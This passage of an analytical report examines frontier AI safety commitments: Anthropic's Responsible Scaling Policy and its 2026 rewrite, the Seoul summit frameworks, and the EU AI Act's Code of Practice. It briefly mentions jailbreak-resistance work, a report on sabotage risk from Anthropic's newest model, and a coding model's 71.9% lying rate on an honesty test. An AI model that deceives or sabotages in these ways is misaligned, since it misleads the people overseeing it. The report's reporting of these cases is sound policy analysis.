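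Competition for staff is another possible motive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which responsible practices spread from one company to the next. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is his own impression, but it would explain why a lab might benefit from a burdensome rule that no customer wanted.

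Karnofsky maintains that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's 2023 article introducing the policies partly supports him, because METR advised companies to leave themselves room to continue if reckless rivals did. But METR also expected a company that continued for this reason to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

### What it changed inside the company

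Karnofsky's best evidence concerns jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized building stronger classifiers for this misuse largely because of pressure from the policy.

Karnofsky gives more weight to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that the partners offering Claude on other platforms ran the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities, but from the published target they all knew that the company's leaders wanted the work done. Without it, he thinks, some teams would have made the effort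 and others would not, and protection would have been weak.

This is one insider's judgement about something that did not happen, and he helped to invent the policy. Some commercial evidence supports it. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei listed the biological safeguards among nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. He also said that rivals sometimes use these safeguards to sell against Anthropic. Amodei was answering a critic and had reason to stress the cost, but if rivals can win business by pointing to a safeguard's strictness, customer demand is unlikely to explain why Anthropic adopted it. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

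Karnofsky describes the effect on security as mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security work faster and to focus on protecting model weights, mainly by limiting how much data can leave its systems at once. Because weights are very large files, this limit slows their theft. He considers this focus a reasonable bet but worries that it drew effort away from duller, broader improvements.

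Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers an unrealistic goal for the time available. Others thought it didn't, and he believes Anthropic could probably have met that lower standard without the limits on outgoing data. In May 2025, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It argued that this kind of misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak that many people could use than from stolen weights. The argument is sensible, but the amendment relaxed the standard in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3 and had to meet it.

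Karnofsky says the policy did harm at higher thresholds. Staff understood the next levels to require security against hackers backed by governments, and he saw no way to reach that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. The goal was too remote to organise work around. The requirement also gave Anthropic a strong reason to conclude that its models had not reached the threshold, since concluding otherwise could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

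The effect on regulation was also limited. Karnofsky observes that much of the most promising regulation that had passed, or come close to passing, consisted of a requirement to have something like an RSP. He knew of no law that came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

He sees some success in building agreement about risks. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a report explaining why it believed it met the standard, and staff who later wanted to loosen a safeguard had to consider how they would explain the change in the next update. But the evidence about danger stayed unclear. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show the risk was low, and nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

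### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved several of its earlier promises into the recommendations, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
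|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Pause, subject to the exception for rivals | No general duty to pause |
| ASL-3 protections already in use | Required | Still required |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Make a case that the risks are acceptable | Threshold removed |
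| A model that doubles the pace of AI progress | Much stronger safeguards, never fully defined | Research projects, more monitoring and reports |

Two new documents partly make up for the loss. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and other safety work, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, not as "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some used only internally, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risk. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed significant material from the public version.

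Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have an extremely capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not oblige it to do so.

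### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping the promise. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Jared Kaplan had given *TIME* much the same explanation. But Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting in anticipation.

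Karnofsky instead attributes the change mainly to the policy's design flaws, especially the distorted incentives at higher thresholds, and says he had been pushing for it since February 2025. The political climate also matters in his account, but he had given up on sufficient regulation some time before. He also doubts that the race is a coordination problem, because he thinks some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, the promise to match careful competitors may never take effect.

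He also argues that pausing alone could backfire. There may be a long period when a lab can't show that its model is safe but also can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. He thinks a company that paused during that period would look alarmist while its rivals raised more money. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. They don't expect the same effect from a Risk Report that admits to high risk and then justifies release anyway.

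Critics see the change as a broken promise. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy and had written an exception into it. That answer fits the 2024 text much better than the 2023 text, under which ordinary competition would not have counted as an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the promise was more binding than it was, and Karnofsky accepts responsibility for the company's part in creating that impression.

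It is harder to establish whether commercial pressure caused the change. Two weeks before version 3.0 removed the entry-level researcher threshold, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached it. The timing looks bad, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change a year earlier, and Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, which covered similar ground. The long preparation also makes it unlikely that the company's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 started the rewrite. Karnofsky's own account still partly supports the critics. He thought a rule that could badly damage the company commercially distorted its judgement, so concern for safety and concern for revenue both favoured the revision.

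Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to a more positive view. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not have kept. They still fault Anthropic for not pushing hard enough for rules that bind everyone, given its argument that a lab can't act safely alone. They also worry that other companies will loosen their frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

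The Roadmap has produced some results. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned long-shot security projects and completed an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The study may well have prompted its decision in June to stop offering zero data retention for its strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met another goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated jailbreak-finding system to compare with its bug bounty programme. These successes are modest, because Anthropic chooses goals that it thinks it can reach and judges the results itself.

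### The threshold in November 2026

Less than nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that it had reached the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from an amended prospectus filed on 10 November for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It did not believe that its newest released model had crossed the threshold.

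The old policy had a threshold very close to this one. It would soon have required Anthropic to reach a level of security that Karnofsky thought impossible without a long halt, to pause, or to use the policy's exception. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to improve the logging of its AI development, do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment and produce further reports.

The announcement also bears on Karnofsky's claim that a company assesses itself more honestly when the answer has milder consequences for it. METR, which saw the unredacted August Risk Report, calculated from the report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of two. The public version gave only "less than a factor of 2". If crossing the threshold had meant a pause, that gap of 0.03 would have mattered a great deal to the company. Most of the relevant researchers at METR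 and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, and Anthropic declared it met in November. The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument, but securities law may also have played a part, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic then slowed down without any rule requiring it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to protect the weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. The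 company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models.

A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from a close reading of the original prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. Karnofsky had also doubted that a policy like the RSP would make any leading company pause or slow significantly. The delay qualifies Mowshowitz's prediction but not Karnofsky's, because Amodei presented the delay as a new decision rather than an RSP requirement.

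Several pressures could explain the decision, though Amodei called it proactive and said that no safety or security incident had caused it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, that a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Investors don't seem to have pushed against the delay. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

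Amodei was also asking Congress for a law to slow the whole industry, and he offered Anthropic's actions as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". The delay was therefore partly an argument for regulation, as the RSP had been in 2023. This time Anthropic did not say in advance what would oblige it to stop. It chose the length of the delay and will decide in January whether its progress is good enough to end the delay. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time, which could bring back self-imposed rules like those Anthropic removed in February.

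## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks that followed

Eight months after Anthropic published its policy, two governments asked the rest of the industry for something similar. On 21 May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Unlike the White House commitments, these had a deadline, so outsiders can compare what companies published before governments asked, what they published as the deadline approached, and what they did after it passed.

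### What the companies promised

Nine of the 16 had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, Abu Dhabi's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu. The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats all eight White House promises in a single sentence as "current best practices".

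The new part was the framework, in which each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The company would also explain which safeguards would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds. Anthropic's 2023 policy already followed this approach, and the two governments had persuaded 15 other companies to accept it in principle.

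The commitments left the companies a lot of freedom. They would choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate", and could change their approach if they published their reasons. The commitments covered only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind the leaders could argue that they did not apply to it. The governments set no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, particularly welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that formal regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

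### Who published a framework, and when

Four companies joined later: the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models. Officials added new names to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

The table covers all 20 companies. Its last three columns show whether each company's framework contained the central elements of the Seoul promise as of December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

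| Signatory | First framework | Danger thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Summer 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | Summer 2024 | No | Yes | No |
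| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Draft February 2025, full version August 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| IBM | None; summary of its existing governance | – | – | – |
| Samsung | None for severe risks; a framework for AI on its devices | – | – | – |
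| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | – | – | – |

The entries for companies without a framework come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the signatories. Only six of the 20 had written down all three elements.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their safety frameworks before the Seoul announcement, so the pledge cannot have caused them. Google is a borderline case, because it released its framework on 17 May and must have known by then what it was about to sign. The summit may have sped up Google's work on the framework, or only determined its release date.

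The other 13 original signatories had no framework when they signed. Seven of them published one by the deadline, six of those in February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) had counted only four frameworks across the industry in September 2024, not including Naver's. METR (2025) counted twelve in March 2025 and again in December. The deadline evidently determined when the seven signatories published. Six companies are very unlikely to have finished in the same month by chance, and after the deadline passed, no signatory still without a framework published one in the rest of 2025.

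The pledge may not be the only reason the signatories published frameworks. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers, neither signed nor published a framework, which suggests that companies without a pledge felt little need for one. But companies chose whether to sign, and those already willing to write a framework had less reason to refuse. Some may also have copied their rivals, since three leading labs had frameworks before anyone else was under pressure. Customer demand probably doesn't explain policies about catastrophic risk.

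Pressure from the US government doesn't explain the February cluster either. The Trump administration had taken office three weeks before the deadline, and Vice President JD Vance used the Paris summit to argue for putting "pro-growth AI policies" first, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) recall in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their frameworks anyway. They had promised other governments they would publish by the deadline, and outsiders could easily have noticed if they hadn't. They may also have been months into drafting by then, with little reason to throw the work away.

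The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories on 19 February 2025. Ten had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge, six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Six signatories had no framework for severe risks, which probably explains the Fs.

The pledge had no visible effect on Mistral, whose own country hosted the summit at which the frameworks fell due. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), last revised after February 2026, still listed Mistral and the same five others as signatories that had not published. In July 2026 Mistral came last of nine companies in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which is graded by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has long called for strong action on catastrophic risk. Mistral replied that the index penalises developers of open models,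 whose customers can build in the controls they need. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised.

The companies that already had frameworks kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, up to 3.4, five of them from 2026. The latest version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June.

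### How strong the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues, most of them from SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against a standard adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked every score for consistency.

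The scoring was based only on the frameworks, not on system cards or research papers. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". A company could, for example, earn points for defining in words the most risk it would accept in each area, and more points for expressing it as a probability and a severity.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul averaged 29%, against 16% for the nine that came later. The early companies had more time to revise and more dangerous models to think about, so the gap doesn't prove that a deadline produces thin documents. Google DeepMind, one of the early three, also scored lower than G42 and Meta,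 which published just before the deadline.

Anthropic's framework scored highest, at an average of 34%. On the researchers' scale, 25% means that a document partially addresses a point with limited information, and 50% means that it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. The score is not the share of risk that the company has removed or the share of its responsibilities that it fulfills. The framework was strongest on governance, at 49%, and weakest on risk analysis, at 21%.

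Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational and say low scores may be natural in so young a field. To estimate what was feasible, they combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all these practices would score 54%. So a good deal of the shortfall exists because companies had not adopted what their rivals had already written down. Much of the rest exists because nobody had worked out the methods or was willing to promise them.

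The scores describe written promises, so a company with careful practices but a vague document would do badly. A company far from the frontier can also promise more freely, because it is less likely to have to act on the promise. Companies outside the five leading developers earned the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the researchers disclose this. They also publish their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

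The results on halting development are the most relevant to the Seoul commitments. No company scored above 50% for a clear policy of stopping development when its safeguards fall short. OpenAI promised to halt development if a model reached its most serious threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta's promise applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might not count if a rival's model could enable it too. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

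Google went further in a later version of its framework, which lets it justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lower standards across the industry, because each company measures itself against the others. Companies that use them can answer that fixed limits put careful developers at a disadvantage while reckless ones carry on. Google's revision also removed several specific promises without a clear explanation, although the Seoul commitments called for companies to publish reasons for such changes.

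Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its general duty to pause in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues had scored an earlier version of its framework. The change is still hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot contain. By July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, but the companies' published texts support their conclusion about Anthropic and Google.

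### xAI's late framework

xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a document marked as a draft. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, calls the draft mostly placeholders, though it did contain specific capability thresholds. xAI set itself a date for the final version, 10 May according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, and missed it. The Midas Project noticed, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, brought the lapse to wider attention three days later.

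In July xAI released Grok 4, its strongest model. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model came with no safety documentation. xAI's full framework, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August, six months after the Seoul deadline and a little over three months after the company's own deadline.

The August version was weaker than the draft in some ways. xAI removed specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI also dropped a promise to let outside experts test its safeguards, and said instead that it "may" show them unredacted documents. xAI gave no clear justification, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting a badly set limit or avoiding an inconvenient one.

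The August version set one clear limit, which was that xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of model honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that loss of control matters more in a model that carries out tasks by itself. xAI's defence would also have been more convincing if the company had written the exception into the framework beforehand.

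By the end of the year, California's new law on frontier models had given xAI a different reason to keep a framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, states that it complies with the law.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it better than its rivals by "meaningful margins", but published no model card with it, the document in which Google usually reports safety tests. On 2 April it told *Fortune* that documentation was "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the release was experimental and that Google would publish a card when the model reached full production. By then Google had already opened the model to all its free users.

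Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release and a week after Nolan and Kahn reported that it was missing. It contained little about safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages that detailed specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them. The press report may have hurried Google, but the company had already promised a card.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Sixty parliamentarians had signed it, and it now lists 63, some of them from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to name the governments and outside experts who test each model.

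Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that the UK AI Security Institute was among those that had checked its models. It told *TIME* that it had also shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It admitted that the institute had received the model only after its release.

The parliamentarians had a weaker case on lateness than on secrecy. The Seoul text sets no time limit for publishing test results and calls for outside evaluation only "as appropriate", so neither the three-week delay nor the institute's late access clearly broke it. But the companies had also promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google declined to answer that question in April and answered it only when a journalist asked again in August. Both *TIME* and Nolan (2025),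 in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, wrongly date the Seoul summit to February 2024; it was held in May.

Google was not unusually slow. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London. British politicians could embarrass the company, but they had passed no law requiring it to report. The government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI while it sought to align with the Trump administration.

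Similar disputes followed in 2026. In February OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity but did not apply all the safeguards that critics thought its framework required. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The same month Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini that scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google told the Midas Project that its earlier evaluations covered the update, then added that it had run further ones. As Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

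## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

A company that broke its Seoul promises risked embarrassment but no fine. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires much of the same work from any company that offers its models in Europe, and companies that fail to do it can be fined. The duties on makers of AI models applied from 2 August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them or issue fines until 2 August 2026.

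### What the law requires

The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Their makers must keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Makers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have further duties. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The maker must notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing such a model, and must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 55, reproduced in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), requires it to assess and reduce risks from the "development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model.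 Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the Commission can also fine a company for giving a false or incomplete answer to a request or for refusing access to a model, and that it normally holds a structured dialogue before ordering a change. In that dialogue, the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

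### The year before enforcement

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, spent the year from August 2025 in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies gave it information and discussed with its staff how to better assess and reduce risks. The Commission describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the approach in that period "very cooperative". Mätzler founded a firm that represents model makers in the EU, so this is a view from the companies' side.

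The dialogues were private, so outsiders can't tell which safeguards a lab changed because of them. The office also had to rely on voluntary cooperation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, pointed out that compliance with requests for information and model access would become mandatory only in August 2026, according to Agence Europe. Anthropic had by then offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, without being required to.

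The AI Office is small for the job. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

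### What the Code added to existing practice

The Act does not specify how a company should assess a risk or when a risk is too high. The Code of Practice, written by independent experts, covers both. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all makers of general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

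A company that follows the safety chapter starts by writing a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. For each systemic risk, it defines measurable levels, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable enough to go on developing, releasing or offering the model. It protects the model against outside hackers and its own staff. It then sends the AI Office a report explaining why it went ahead, and keeps its records for at least ten years.

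Much of this was familiar from the labs' own frameworks. METR found in December 2025 that 11 of the 12 published frameworks covered the security of model weights, and that all 12 described some safeguards on release and some form of accountability. The Code's drafters had evidently learned from the labs, as Karnofsky had hoped regulators would from policies like Anthropic's. But only seven frameworks addressed whether tests bring out everything a model can do, and a company whose tests fail to do so may underestimate a danger.

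The clearest differences lie in how a company governs itself. The Future of Life Institute (2025) set the Code's governance measures beside the frameworks of leading labs:

| What the Code requires | Frameworks with something similar | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| A body that oversees risk management | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | xAI; Meta's is unclear |
| Audits | Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly of security | Meta, xAI; Google DeepMind mentions audits only as an example |
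| Ways for staff to report concerns | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI in part | Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Reports to a public authority | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for some dangerous models | OpenAI, Meta; xAI says only that it may notify authorities |

The Anthropic and OpenAI documents in this comparison predate the final Code, so the Code cannot have caused what they contain. Its governance measures mostly matched what these two labs had already put in writing, while xAI had much more to add. The institute compared only documents, so it may have missed some of what the labs do. Google, for example, may protect whistleblowers under a company policy that its safety framework doesn't mention.

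Regular reporting to a regulator was new for all the labs. Anthropic's policy at the time included telling the US government if a model needed stronger protections, and Google's included sharing information with "appropriate" authorities, but neither lab had promised a government the full reasoning behind each release. The Code also requires companies to log how and why they change their frameworks, whereas Google had previously been able to drop specific promises without a clear explanation.

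Outside testing also went from optional to required. The Seoul text called for it "as appropriate". Under the Code, independent evaluators must test a model unless the company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or cannot find qualified evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Both exemptions could apply often, because labs usually release families of similar models and qualified evaluators are scarce.

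CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thinks it may shape expectations elsewhere. *Global AI Governance Overview* argues that the chapter demands risk levels and numerical indicators without giving enough guidance on how to build a system that works. The two views are compatible, since a regulator can be clear about which documents it wants before anyone knows how to measure the risks those documents must describe.

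### Why most companies signed

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must prove in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, which is a strong incentive for a lab that has already written a safety framework.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European companies with no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to matter to them. Customers may have given companies another reason to sign. Forrester analyst Enza Iannopollo expected the rules to affect how any company using general-purpose models manages its suppliers, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

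Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Signing would have required more changes from Meta than from Anthropic or OpenAI, because Meta's framework did not include audits or make clear who was responsible for oversight. But Kaplan objected to the Code in general and did not single out the safety chapter.

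xAI did the reverse and signed only the safety chapter. When it announced the decision, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would damage innovation and that the copyright terms overreached. It must therefore show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The choice is odd at first sight, since xAI's governance was among the weakest in the institute's comparison. It makes more sense if copyright was the expensive part. A safety chapter that leaves a company to set its own risk levels is easier to accept than limits on what it may train on.

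Mistral signed the Code although it had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. The most likely explanation is that signing the Code helped it meet a legal obligation, unlike the Seoul promise. Mistral may also have judged that the safety chapter did not yet apply to its models, or given the AI Office a framework that it has not made public.

### Harmful manipulation

Most of the dangers in the Code already appeared in the labs' frameworks, which makes it hard to tell whether a lab tests for them because of the law. One exception is harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort what people believe or do on a large scale, for example by swaying an election. Few labs had listed it before 2025, and business customers have little reason to pay for tests of it.

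The Code names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The list came out of a dispute between participants who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the list as a compromise in which only manipulation touches on fundamental rights, and only to a limited extent. Manipulation was therefore included partly because of European politics, which makes it easier to trace the Code's influence when manipulation appears in company documents.

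| Company | Accepted the safety chapter | Manipulation in its published frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | No | Yes, by March 2025 |
| Google | Yes | Yes, from version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, from December 2025, but only in its compliance framework |
| OpenAI | Yes | No, as of December 2025 |
| Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, xAI | Yes | No, as of December 2025 |
| Meta | No | No, as of December 2025 |

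The entries are based mainly on METR's comparison. They are consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which found that several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment or self-replication in 2025.

Google's framework is the best evidence that the Code had an effect. Google added harmful manipulation in version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the Code came out and seven weeks after the duties began. The wording also suggests the Code's influence. METR's general name for this danger is "advanced persuasion", and Nvidia had written "persuasion and manipulation", but Google and later Anthropic used the Code's phrase, "harmful manipulation". Google may have been studying the danger for some time, in which case the Code had more influence on when Google added it to the framework and what Google called it than on whether Google worked on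 it.

Anthropic added manipulation to its compliance framework but not to the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), even when it replaced that policy in February 2026. The company evidently accepts that the law requires it to assess manipulation but does not consider manipulation one of the catastrophic risks its voluntary policy should cover. Without the Code, Anthropic would probably have published less about manipulation, or nothing.

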